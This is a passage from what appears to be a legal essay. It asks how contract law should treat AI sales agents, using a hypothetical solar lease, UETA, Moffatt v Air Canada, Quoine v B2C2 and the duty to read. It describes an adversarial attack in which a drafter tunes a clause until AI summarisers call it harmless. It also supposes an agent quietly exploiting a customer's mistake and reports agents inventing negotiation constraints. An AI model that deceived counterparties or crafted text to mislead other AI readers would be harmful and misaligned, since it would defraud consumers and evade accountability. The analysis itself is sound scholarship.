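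Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models in the opinion experiments: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. All six are older than the models that lead Epoch's index. The persuasion gap may have widened since, and newer models may no longer have some of the weaknesses in bargaining. A party to a lawsuit therefore needs evidence about the model the deployer used.

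### Proof from conversation logs

An expert for the homeowner could start with the log of the conversation and measure how much each side wrote, how fast the agent replied and how many factual claims it made. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims automatically, using one step to pick out the claims in each message and another to check them by searching the web. If the agent sent the homeowner hundreds of claims over nine days, each within a second of her question, the log would be direct evidence of a gap in speed and would show roughly how much she had to read.

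The number of claims the agent sent the homeowner would be much weaker evidence that the gap changed her decision. Claims and persuasion are closely related in the averages of 13 groups of conversations, but a particular person who received many claims was not necessarily persuaded by them. She may have already decided on solar panels and skimmed most of what the agent sent.

An expert may also count the wrong feature. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage partly to emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the later experiments the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them. An agent may therefore have been persuasive even if its log contains no emphatic language, while an ordinary salesman may be very emphatic without being effective.

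The customer's own reactions are weak evidence of whether the agent deceived her. In the persuasion experiments, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). So neither the homeowner thanking the agent for its honesty at the end of the log nor her later feeling that it tricked her should carry much weight for or against the supplier.

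She may have trouble getting the logs. She can probably save her own conversation, but to show a pattern she would need other customers' as well. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest, because transcripts often contain personal data and because anyone with transcripts labelled for persuasive effect could use them to train more persuasive models. A supplier could reasonably raise the same two objections in court.

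### Proof by re-running the negotiation

A negotiation log records only what happened, so someone has to run the negotiation again to find out what a less capable seller would have achieved. Project Deal is a good template for this because it changed the AI model while keeping the people, goods and instructions the same.

For the solar lease, an expert could proceed as follows:

1. Give the supplier's agent the instructions and information it had when it dealt with the homeowner.
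2. Recruit people who resemble her and assign them at random to that agent, to a weaker model or to a human salesman.
3. Repeat this many times, and compare how many people sign and on what terms.
4. Run the agent again at human speed and message length, to see whether its advantage depends on those.

Repeating the comparison is essential because a single sale can misrepresent the gap. In Project Deal, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent got only $35 for the same stone. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. On average, though, an Opus seller got only $2.68 more. The $30 difference on the ruby is about eleven times that average, so a lawyer who showed the court only the ruby would exaggerate the usual gap.

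The choice of whom to compare the AI with can mislead just as badly. The AI persuader led ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and coached debaters by 4.1, and the debaters tied with it when it was slowed down. Each side's expert could pick the figure that suits their client. The fairest comparison is probably with the person the supplier would otherwise have sent, which in this trade means a competent salesman. But if the question is whether the gap exceeds anything older law dealt with, the court should compare the AI with the best human it can find.

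Another weakness of the re-run is that the people standing in for the homeowner know they are in a test and won't be paying for panels for 20 years. They may also know more than she did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4), so well-informed substitutes would make the gap look smaller than it was for her. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time of the trial, so the re-run would test a different agent.

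### Proof from what other customers got

If a supplier with thousands of leases uses both an agent and human salesmen, an expert can compare what the agent's customers pay with what the salesmen's customers pay. This gives evidence about real people's decisions that neither a log nor a re-run can provide.

But the two groups of customers may differ in other ways, which could explain the difference in price. In Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for their initial asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Similarly, a solar supplier might use its agent mainly in districts with larger roofs and wealthier owners. The expert has to allow for such differences but can do so only if someone recorded them.

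Records of signed leases also leave out everyone who refused. Suppose the agent's customers pay the same as the salesmen's customers, but the agent persuades twice as many doubtful people to sign. The price data would show no gap, even though the agent would be getting leases that no salesman could have got. Total scores in the chip-trading game are similarly misleading, since humans and GPT-4o reached nearly equal totals by quite different strategies.

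Finally, the supplier can object that an average describes its customers in general and not the homeowner, who may have been a shrewd buyer the agent never outmatched. The comparison works best when customers sign similar contracts, as they did when firms used printed forms. If the agent writes different terms for everyone, there may be no lease close enough to hers to compare, and she would have to rely on her own log and on re-running her negotiation.

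## Deciding whose act and whose knowledge count

Evidence of what an AI agent can do helps the homeowner only if the court has a reason to look at the agent. She would be suing the supplier, and a company acts and learns only through others. So before a court applies any rule about agreement, deception or care, it has to decide whose acts and whose knowledge count as the supplier's. American law is clear about acts but much less clear about knowledge, where very capable agents cause more problems.

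### Acts: the American statutes

The main source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The federal E-SIGN Act applies alongside UETA.

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a human reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button she knows will complete a purchase. The solar lease is a contract of this kind.

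The drafters wanted to stop people from escaping such deals by arguing that no human had intended them at the time. They wrote in their official comment that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. Under section 9, a message from the machine is therefore the act of the person who runs it. If a shop's computer orders more stock when supplies run low, the shop has placed the order.

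In 1999 the drafters were thinking of fixed programs, but they foresaw that a computer might one day learn from experience and write its own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They also left the rest of contract law unchanged, including the law of mistake. Section 14 therefore prevents the supplier from denying that it made the lease, but it does not settle whether the homeowner can get out of it.

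### Whether such a deal is a contract at all

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that language model output with no human intention behind it should not bind anyone. Under the objective theory of contract, whether people have agreed depends on what a reasonable observer would conclude. If one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts, that observer would see an agreement, so the theory seems to produce a binding contract between two programs that have no mental states. Toomey thinks this result is absurd and concludes that the theory cannot be right if taken literally.

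In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the contracts scholar David Hoffman sets out Toomey's two reasons. The first is that words nobody meant may have no meaning. If clouds happened to spell out a promise, nobody would have promised anything. The second is that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, all depend on what people think and want.

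Toomey would keep a weaker version of the theory, which he takes from the legal scholar Larry Solan. On this view, courts look at outward signs because they are good evidence of what people actually agreed. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had been drinking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking, and the court held him to the sale. Solan would explain the ruling by saying that courts can't trust what people say they meant once they regret a deal. Cohen, in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, counts this as one of four objective theories that contract law uses, so rejecting the literal version would leave much of the law unchanged.

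Hoffman largely agrees with Toomey about the theory but thinks courts will rarely see Toomey's example. Legislatures in 49 states have already decided that electronic agents can form contracts. Hoffman expects disputes in which somebody authorised an agent but not the particular deal. He imagines a company whose purchasing agent makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the company to cover some of its suppliers' losses. The suppliers rely on the deals and ship the goods, and on Monday the company's staff take delivery and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman argues that if the company could escape by blaming its agent, deployers would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of their agents' actions.

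Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, thinks there was never a problem, because contract law is neutral about technology. She argues that only the output of a party's software matters, regardless of how complex the software is or how it computed that output. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion from the purpose of intent in contract law, which is to separate serious commitments from social talk. Courts have never had to inspect anyone's mind to make that distinction. They need words or conduct, and a person or firm that can be held responsible for them.

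Gervais and Nay then apply the ordinary law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. If a firm presents an AI agent as its negotiator, customers can reasonably believe that the agent may make deals for the firm. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The more discretion the firm gives the agent, the more of the risk the firm bears. A University of Ottawa essay calls it a fiction to treat the people behind such systems as "offerors", since they don't know when the system will make an offer or on what terms. That is true, but without this fiction nobody would be responsible for the offer.

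For the solar lease, Hoffman and Mik have the better argument. The homeowner is a human who meant to sign, and the supplier used the agent to get signatures like hers. But Mik's point about output is limited, because output shows what the parties agreed to and some rules depend on what one of them knew.

### Statements: the Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline then refused the reduction.

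Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

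Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether a business took reasonable care to make its statements accurate, so the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot knew. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the American statutes well.

A deployer may be liable for statements that nobody told its agent to make. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to. Under ordinary agency law, a firm is generally liable for misrepresentations that its agent makes within the agent's authority. Fraud is harder to prove because it also requires scienter. These rules don't help the homeowner much, because everything the supplier's agent told her was true.

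### Knowledge: a sale at 250 times the market price

The leading case on what a firm knows when its software makes the deal is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a firm that traded on it. No human took part in the trades when they happened:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. That program made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades, meaning those that keep a market supplied with buyers and sellers. It stopped placing new orders, and the old ones gradually ran out.
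2. On 19 April, with few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. (Ether and bitcoin are cryptocurrencies.) It automatically bought ether for them, paying in bitcoin, at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program had too few orders from which to calculate a price. It used a fallback that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written into it: 10 bitcoin for one ether.
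4. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate.
5. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which has two versions in Singapore law. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. The other version comes from equity, a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law. It applies if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake and the party who was not mistaken behaved unconscionably.

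Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so Quoine asked the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the sale, where the mistake would have been obvious. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review each deal before it went through.

The majority instead considered what Boonen knew. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what he had programmed it to do. The judges considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because a programmer might later discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

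Critics had objected that no programmer can foresee a particular future mistake. Two of them, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, compared the idea to prophecy by Nostradamus. The court replied that it was enough to know of a type of mistake. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. He was not acting to take advantage, because he had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had already reduced it from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

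Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge, said the court should ask what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had shown what he thought at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

### When the agent finds out and no human does

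The majority's test worked in *Quoine* because someone had decided in advance what the program would do. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, thinks the case was relatively easy because a court could check the programmer's knowledge against the code. Today's AI agents may answer the same question differently on different days, and nobody writes their answers beforehand.

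Suppose also that on the sixth day the homeowner writes that she is glad the lease guarantees her $210 a month for all 20 years. In fact, the payment rises by 2.9 per cent a year, to about $360 a month in the last year. The agent replies with a true remark about the warranty, and she signs three days later. No employee reads the exchange.

The homeowner's mistake is of the kind the law requires, because she thinks the supplier is promising her a fixed payment. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal followed, a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that the trainer thought the oats were old. If a human salesman had read the homeowner's message and carried on, she would have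 a good claim.

Under the *Quoine* test she probably has none. The supplier's engineers knew nothing about her, and many people knowingly sign leases with rising payments, so they had not designed an offer that only a mistaken customer would accept. The supplier avoided knowing of her mistake by replacing the one employee who would have noticed it. Low and Mik had similarly warned that firms that trade by algorithm escape the rule on mistake if only human awareness at the time of the deal counts.

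Mance's test suits her better, because any reasonable person who read her message would see the mistake. American law may help her too. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, summarise the rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial code that American courts often follow. A mistaken party may escape a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal seriously worse for her and was not a risk she bore. It must also be true that either the other side knew or "had reason to know" of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

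A supplier whose server held her message arguably had reason to know. Under section 15 of UETA, a message counts as received even if no individual is aware of it. But the drafters compared this to a posted notice that the recipient never reads, and a person can receive a notice without knowing its contents.

The result changes if she never mentions the payment and the agent infers her mistake from a pattern in her questions that no salesman would have noticed. A reasonable person who read the whole log would see nothing wrong. Mance's test then doesn't help her, and neither does the American one if "reason to know" means what a person could have worked out. Both tests are limited to what an ordinary person could perceive, so the further the agent's insight exceeds a person's, the less of it counts as the supplier's knowledge.

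She would also have trouble proving what the agent had inferred. Hoffman notes that companies are learning to record what an agent received and did, but a trustworthy account of why it acted may not exist. He cites 2025 research by Anthropic in which hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but its stated reasoning mentioned those hints only about a quarter of the time. If a lawyer asks the agent afterwards, it composes a new answer. Hoffman has also drafted a contract clause that would keep such reasoning out of court. Its exceptions include fraud and unconscionability, but it does not mention mistake.

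### Whether attribution hides the capability gap

Attributing the agent's acts to the supplier may seem to remove the capability gap, because the judge then compares the homeowner with the supplier rather than with the agent, as in any dispute between a customer and a company.

This worry is mostly mistaken about acts. If the agent's acts are the supplier's, the supplier talked to her for nine days, answered at once at any hour and drafted a contract for her alone. Under section 9 of UETA, a court decides the effect of an electronic record from the context and surrounding circumstances. A judge applying a relative test can therefore consider everything the supplier was able to do through its agent, just as if the supplier had sent a team of expert negotiators.

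Section 10 of UETA addresses a difference between people and machines in catching mistakes. If someone types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from another person's electronic agent, she may be able to undo the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, follow the rules on returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this protection. The drafters reasoned that two people are more likely to catch an error before anyone acts on it, whereas with a machine, the seller may have shipped the goods before anyone notices.

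Stern and Greenwood treat the rule as also covering an agent's own mistakes, such as buying 100 mugs instead of one. But the official comment limits the rule to errors by individuals and leaves an agent's errors mostly to the general law of mistake. A confirmation screen is enough to satisfy the rule, and the rule does not protect someone who pressed the right button but misunderstood the contract.

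The worry is justified for knowledge. In *Quoine* the majority examined what Boonen could foresee, and he had ordinary human foresight. If courts treat AI agents the same way, a supplier could use its agent's abilities to obtain a lease, yet be treated as knowing only what its staff know when the customer sues. A court comparing the customer with the supplier would then overlook part of what gave the supplier its advantage.

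### Charging the firm with what its agent knows

If a human salesman learns in the course of his work that a customer has misunderstood the contract, courts generally treat the company as knowing it too, even if he tells nobody. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. Without it, a company could protect itself by making sure its salesmen never reported anything. Gervais and Nay point out that in criminal cases against companies, courts have sometimes gone further and added together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations to account.

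If courts did the same with AI agents, the supplier would have known of the homeowner's mistake on the sixth day. If courts can combine what five employees know into knowledge that none of them had, they should also be able to treat a company as knowing what its agent received and acted on, without deciding whether the agent has a mind. The objection that an electronic agent is a tool, and so can't know anything, relies on a description that UETA's drafters wrote for fixed programs. They expected courts to take account of programs that learn.

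The amount of information is a more serious problem. A salesman forgets much of what customers tell him, but an agent may keep every message from thousands of homeowners and be able to draw a great many conclusions from them. If the law treated the supplier as knowing all of this, almost any customer could argue that the supplier had known of her mistake, and the rule would void too many contracts.

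A sensible limit would be to count only what the agent received in dealing with that customer and any conclusion its conduct shows it used. The homeowner's message about the fixed payment would easily qualify. To prove that the agent inferred something without saying so, her expert could rerun the negotiation with some people who understand that the payment rises and some who don't. If the agent consistently avoided discussing price only with those who misunderstood, that would be good evidence that it had detected and exploited the mistake.

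She may not need to extend the law if the supplier's staff suspected that customers were mistaken. The Singapore Court of Appeal treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, and Hoffman expects a similar rule to make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know about its weekend purchases. Suppose earlier complaints had shown the supplier's managers that customers often believed the payment was fixed, and the managers left the agent running to profit from that mistake. Under *Quoine*, their knowledge would count even if they acquired it after the agent was programmed, and knowing about the type of mistake would be enough. Her lawyer should therefore ask for the complaints file as well as the agent's logs.

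## Deciding whether the person agreed: assent and the duty to read

The homeowner signed the solar lease, so she and the supplier have a contract, but she may dispute whether she agreed to everything in its 41 pages. Suppose a clause on page 33 requires her to pay all the remaining instalments at once if she sells the house and the buyer doesn't take over the lease. She never read that page, and nobody at the supplier did either, because its agent wrote the lease for her alone.

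### What the duty to read requires

American courts would normally hold her to the clause under the duty to read, which covers any terms a person could have read before signing or clicking. Knapp (2015), in *Is There a "Duty to Read"?*, points out that "duty" is misleading, because nobody can sue her for not reading. He compares the rule with the "duty" to mitigate, which stops the victim of a broken contract from recovering losses she could reasonably have avoided. In both cases the court treats a person as if she had taken sensible steps to protect herself.

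Courts also call the rule a "conclusive presumption" that people know what they sign. Evidence can rebut an ordinary presumption but not a conclusive one, so a judge may treat the presumption as true even when everyone in the courtroom knows it is false. Knapp would reduce the rule to a "presumption of knowing assent" that does not shield a drafter's wrongdoing.

In practice the rule already has exceptions. Knapp's list includes these:

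- **Ambiguity.** Someone who signs an unclear contract has not agreed to the drafter's interpretation of it, and courts often give her the benefit of the doubt.
- **No real signature.** Someone forged it, signed without authority or forced her to sign.
- **Mistake.** If both sides misunderstood what the document contained, a court can correct the text. If only the signer did, she usually loses unless the drafter knew and hid the truth or misled her.
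- **Fraud.** A lie about what kind of document she is signing may release her. Other lies help less, because courts often hold that nobody can reasonably rely on a spoken statement that the written contract contradicts.
- **Unfairness or surprise.** Courts can refuse to enforce extremely one-sided terms. Some also give insurance customers the cover they reasonably expected, even if the policy's wording excludes it.

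### What the reasons for the rule assume

Knapp finds several reasons for the rule. Courts want to protect written contracts from later attack because they suspect that many people who plead ignorance are lying, and because making every contract understandable to everyone would cost too much. They also want to protect those who rely on a signature, such as the supplier who orders panels and sends installers once the homeowner signs. Knapp notes that this argument works only if the drafter relied in good faith, so it fails if the drafter knew of her mistake or caused it. Finally, some scholars treat a signature as consent to any terms in the document that the signer could legitimately expect.

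These reasons are much weaker if she could not have read the contract. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, argues that the duty to read assumes a consumer who can understand what she signs. He also cites Robin Kar and Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote that freedom of contract assumes "parties with equal capacities" to settle on terms that benefit both.

Reading must also take no more time than the signer can reasonably spend. At 400 words a page, the solar lease would take a little over an hour to read, which is not much to ask before a 20-year commitment. But it is absurd to expect people to read the terms of everything they click. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take an average of 40 minutes a day. Courts rarely consider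 this total because they see one contract at a time.

### Whether people read, and whether they could understand

Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 people shopping for software online. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) reports that only about one or two in a thousand opened the licence, and that the few who opened it read only a small part. Ordinary customers are therefore unlikely to read routine terms, though they may be more careful with a 20-year lease than with software.

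The evidence on whether people could understand the terms is less clear. In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019), Benoliel and Becher applied standard readability tests to the sign-in agreements of 500 popular American websites. On average, the agreements scored about the same as academic journal articles. According to a review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, Benoliel and Becher concluded that firms should have to write agreements with good readability scores and that judges should relax the duty to read when a contract is unreadable.

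Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reached a different result in *The Readability of Contracts* (2024), which studied two million contracts and found that the median scores of consumer agreements were very close to those of daily news. Hoffman, in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, stresses another of Arbel's findings, that readability tests do not agree well with one another. That weakens Benoliel and Becher's case, but it also weakens Arbel's comparison with the news, which uses a composite of the same tests. Hoffman's observation still holds that consumer contracts contain a lot of text and people don't read it, and simpler words alone would not change that.

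Courts have mostly responded by asking whether a customer had fair notice that terms existed. Notice matters most when a website puts its terms behind a link and treats anyone who uses the site as agreeing. Knapp finds that courts are less and less open to a challenge when customers have to click "I agree".

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, went further in its Restatement of Consumer Contracts (2024). The introduction to a 2022 draft, which Blasie quotes, said extra disclosures and alerts were unlikely to help consumers much, since they would not read long forms anyway. The Restatement relies mainly on courts reviewing the terms themselves. It also tells courts to interpret standard terms in line with the consumer's reasonable expectations. Arbel and Hoffman see a weakness in relying on those expectations, because consumers learn what to expect from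 the contracts firms already give them. People who have seen only harsh terms are unlikely to expect a protective one.

### A different contract for every customer

Defenders of the duty to read have a good reply to the evidence that few people read contracts. If some customers compare terms and buy elsewhere, a seller has a reason to improve its form for everyone who signs it.

This reply depends on every customer getting the same form. If the supplier's agent writes each lease separately, a careful customer who objects to page 33 changes only her own lease. The agent may also be able to tell who is careful. In her Jotwell review of earlier work by Arbel and Samuel Becher, Stacy-Ann Elvy describes their worry that firms will offer better terms to customers they expect to check, and worse terms to the rest. After nine days of messages, an agent might predict quite well who will check. Customers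 who never read would then lose the protection that careful ones used to give them. A regulator or consumer group that asked for the supplier's lease would receive thousands of different ones.

Firms already study how to keep people from reading contract terms. Blasie reports that when AT&T added a clause sending disputes to private arbitration, it tested the envelope, cover letter and contract to make sure customers would not read the clause. An AI agent could look for the design that works on a particular homeowner, while AT&T had to find one that worked on customers in general.

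Terms written for a single contract also make the Restatement harder to apply. Its commentary directs courts to the ordinary perspective of consumers in "the type of transaction at issue". A court can investigate what people expect from a typical solar lease, but it will learn less about a clause that appears in only one lease.

Contracts written for one person also have advantages. In *Pure Imagination*, Lingwall and Hyde (2025) imagine "anti-adhesion" contracts, which AI systems would negotiate individually with huge numbers of people at little cost, instead of offering take-it-or-leave-it forms. A homeowner who expects to move within five years could ask for a lease that allows for it. Lingwall and Hyde also see risks of manipulation, invented facts and "meaning chaos". They propose judging such contracts by *contractual distance*, which is how far the parties were from real agreement,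 and *contractual entropy*, which is the amount of legal and factual uncertainty. Where both are high, they suggest that tort law may suit the dispute better than contract law.

Their proposal would let a court ask whether the supplier wronged the homeowner, instead of pretending that she agreed to page 33. But this would help her less than it first appears, because she would still have to show a wrong, and the agent told her nothing false. If the lease is clearly worded, it also has little entropy, however far its terms are from what she had in mind.

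### A duty to write contracts that people can understand

Blasie would also put a duty on the seller. He proposes a statute requiring a take-it-or-leave-it consumer contract to be understandable to the average consumer it is meant for. If it is not, no contract forms, even if its terms are fair. State and federal authorities have adopted more than 500 plain-language laws, but he considers most of them too weak to have much effect.

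He answers five objections:

1. Nobody can make every contract understandable to every consumer.
2. The consumer's understanding is irrelevant to contract law, and is not the seller's responsibility.
3. The duty would make contracts unpredictable and disrupt commerce.
4. The market will lead lawyers to write more clearly anyway.
5. The duty would end up harming consumers.

AI agents make the feasibility objection much weaker. A supplier whose agent can write a 41-page lease for one homeowner can have the agent write it at her reading level and check whether she has understood it. Testing such a lease on an average consumer would also make little sense, because the supplier intended it for her. The court could instead ask whether she had a fair chance of understanding it.

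The worry about predictability is more serious. Under Blasie's rule an incomprehensible contract does not exist, so a homeowner could lose even a good lease. A court could limit the damage by striking out only the clause she had no fair chance to understand. The duty also doesn't help people who could understand a contract but never open it. Blasie accepts this, since he wants people to have a real opportunity to understand, even if they don't use it.

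### When an AI system can do the reading

*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) argues that software might remove the reading problem altogether. Its "smart readers" are AI tools that simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the user, interpret the terms and rank the contract against others. A short version in The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), gives an example that Arbel and Becher produced with a language model. A buyer sees the word "severability" in a tablet's licence and clicks for help. The smart reader explains that if a court finds one part of the licence unenforceable, the rest still applies.

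Arbel and Becher resist the conclusion that courts should be stricter with people who don't read, even though much of the case for protecting them seems to disappear if anyone can get such explanations in seconds. They warn that judges and policymakers might "relax their guard prematurely".

Judges would not need a new doctrine to expect people to consult a chatbot before signing. Blasie cites a 2008 federal decision from Pennsylvania about a man who signed a junkyard's release form he could not read. The court reasoned that he could have asked a man who read both English and Spanish to translate it, or asked for a Spanish-speaking employee. Courts are similarly unsympathetic to people who could have consulted a lawyer and chose not to. A judge who reasons this way could easily decide that the homeowner should have asked a chatbot about the lease.

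But an AI reader can leave out important terms. *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (Arbel, 2024) reports a later test in which language models shortened contracts by 66.9 per cent and cut reading time by nearly 15 minutes. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable only as far as the law allowed, but a simplified version dropped that qualification, so a customer with a legal right to a refund might never have asked for one. A simplified *Wall Street Journal* arbitration clause left out the customer's right to complain to government agencies. The models in that test are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but users still can't see what a summary has omitted unless they read the original. Arbel (2022) adds that a person misled by an AI reader has little recourse against either its maker or the seller.

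The drafter may also write text to fool the reader. Computer scientists call this an adversarial attack, in which someone chooses an input that exploits a model's statistical workings to make it give a wrong answer. The supplier's agent could run thousands of versions of page 33 through the popular AI readers and keep one that they all summarise as harmless. A human translator standing in a junkyard did not face anything like this. If a supplier used such an attack, a court should refuse to apply the duty to read, because the supplier could not in good faith rely on a signature it obtained by hiding what the clause meant.

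For honest contracts, it would be fairer to count what an AI reader actually told the customer and ignore what it might have told her. If the homeowner used one and it pointed out the clause on page 33, she knew about the clause. If she didn't use one, the court should ask what an ordinary person could have managed unaided. People who use AI readers would then have fewer excuses in court than people who don't, which might discourage some from using them. This drawback seems minor, since most people would rather avoid a bad term than argue about it later.

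### Disclosures for agents, and agents that refuse

In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, Busch argues that legislators should not let sellers disclose less to customers whose agents can look things up, because a customer's protection would then depend on the quality of her agent, which she may be unable to judge. He would have sellers disclose more, in a structured, machine-readable form. EU law has begun to move this way. The Digital Services Act requires some information in a machine-readable format, and between 2026 and 2030 various kinds of product will need a digital passport with details of materials and repair.

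Busch concedes that so much detail would be counterproductive for human readers. Combining it with an unchanged duty to read would also be dangerous, because a person without an agent would be bound by terms that the drafter never expected a human to read in full. Sellers would need to keep providing a version for people.

Pasquale and Carter expect agents to be most useful for turning terms down. They start from Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu's proposal that courts enforce only the online terms a firm has communicated cooperatively enough for both sides to share their meaning. Firms would then have to ask for each privacy concession briefly and clearly. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even these requests, so they suggest that a person could answer a few questions about her preferences and her agent would decline any request that conflicted with them.

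Pasquale and Carter expect firms to fight back. Firms could promote lenient agents of their own through the app stores, or buy consent cheaply. A bank might offer a small one-off discount for permission to track everything a customer does in other apps, and the combined data from many customers would be worth far more to it than the discounts cost. A firm could also cut off people whose agents refuse, so Pasquale and Carter suggest a law against doing that to existing customers.

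Refusing a term works best when the deal can go ahead without it, as with permission to track someone. The clause on page 33 is part of the lease, and Pasquale and Carter think firms almost never negotiate such terms with individuals. That may change when the supplier has an agent that can rewrite the lease in minutes. The homeowner's agent could ask the supplier to remove the clause, though her monthly payment might rise in return.

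### When the person's own agent clicks "I agree"

If the homeowner's agent accepts the lease for her, the acceptance is legally hers. It is harder to decide whether she also counts as knowing what her agent read. The old legal fiction is that the signer read the contract, but here the software read all 41 pages and she did not. If a human assistant had read page 33 for her, courts would usually treat his knowledge as hers.

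This could leave her worse off than if she had clicked without reading, since she could no longer call the clause a surprise. Pasquale and Carter warn that if her agent misunderstood the clause, the electronic-transactions statutes may keep the contract in force. She would then have to seek compensation from the agent's developer, under law that is still unsettled.

A court that treats her as knowing page 33 because her agent read it should at least treat the supplier as knowing what its own agent read, including her message on the sixth day about a fixed payment. Otherwise the customer would be the only party held responsible for what its agent read.

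### Terms that no human wrote or read

Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the text. Ordinary people were right about half the time, lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. They conclude that where a contract is silent, courts could use a model's predictions as evidence of what the parties would have agreed.

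The method works because people bargained over those contracts, so the visible terms reflect the same bargain as the hidden one. Arbel and Hoffman think this may fail when AI agents write the contract. A model might fill the gap just as smoothly, but it would no longer be recovering any human intention. They add that agency law can make a firm responsible for its agent's acts but cannot explain how a particular clause expresses the will of someone who never read, wrote or thought about it. Courts might look instead at the instructions each side gave its agent. If the supplier told its agent to protect it against customers who move house, the clause on page 33 carries out a human decision. If it only told the agent to maximise profit, the clause is much harder to connect with anything a person at the supplier wanted.

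The supplier can reasonably answer that company directors enforce standard forms they have never read, and nobody thinks this odd. But somebody could ask the lawyer who wrote those forms what a clause was for. The supplier can still claim that it relied on having a signed lease with set payments. Its claim to have relied on the clause on page 33 would be less convincing if none of its staff knew the clause existed.

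### Applying the rules to page 33

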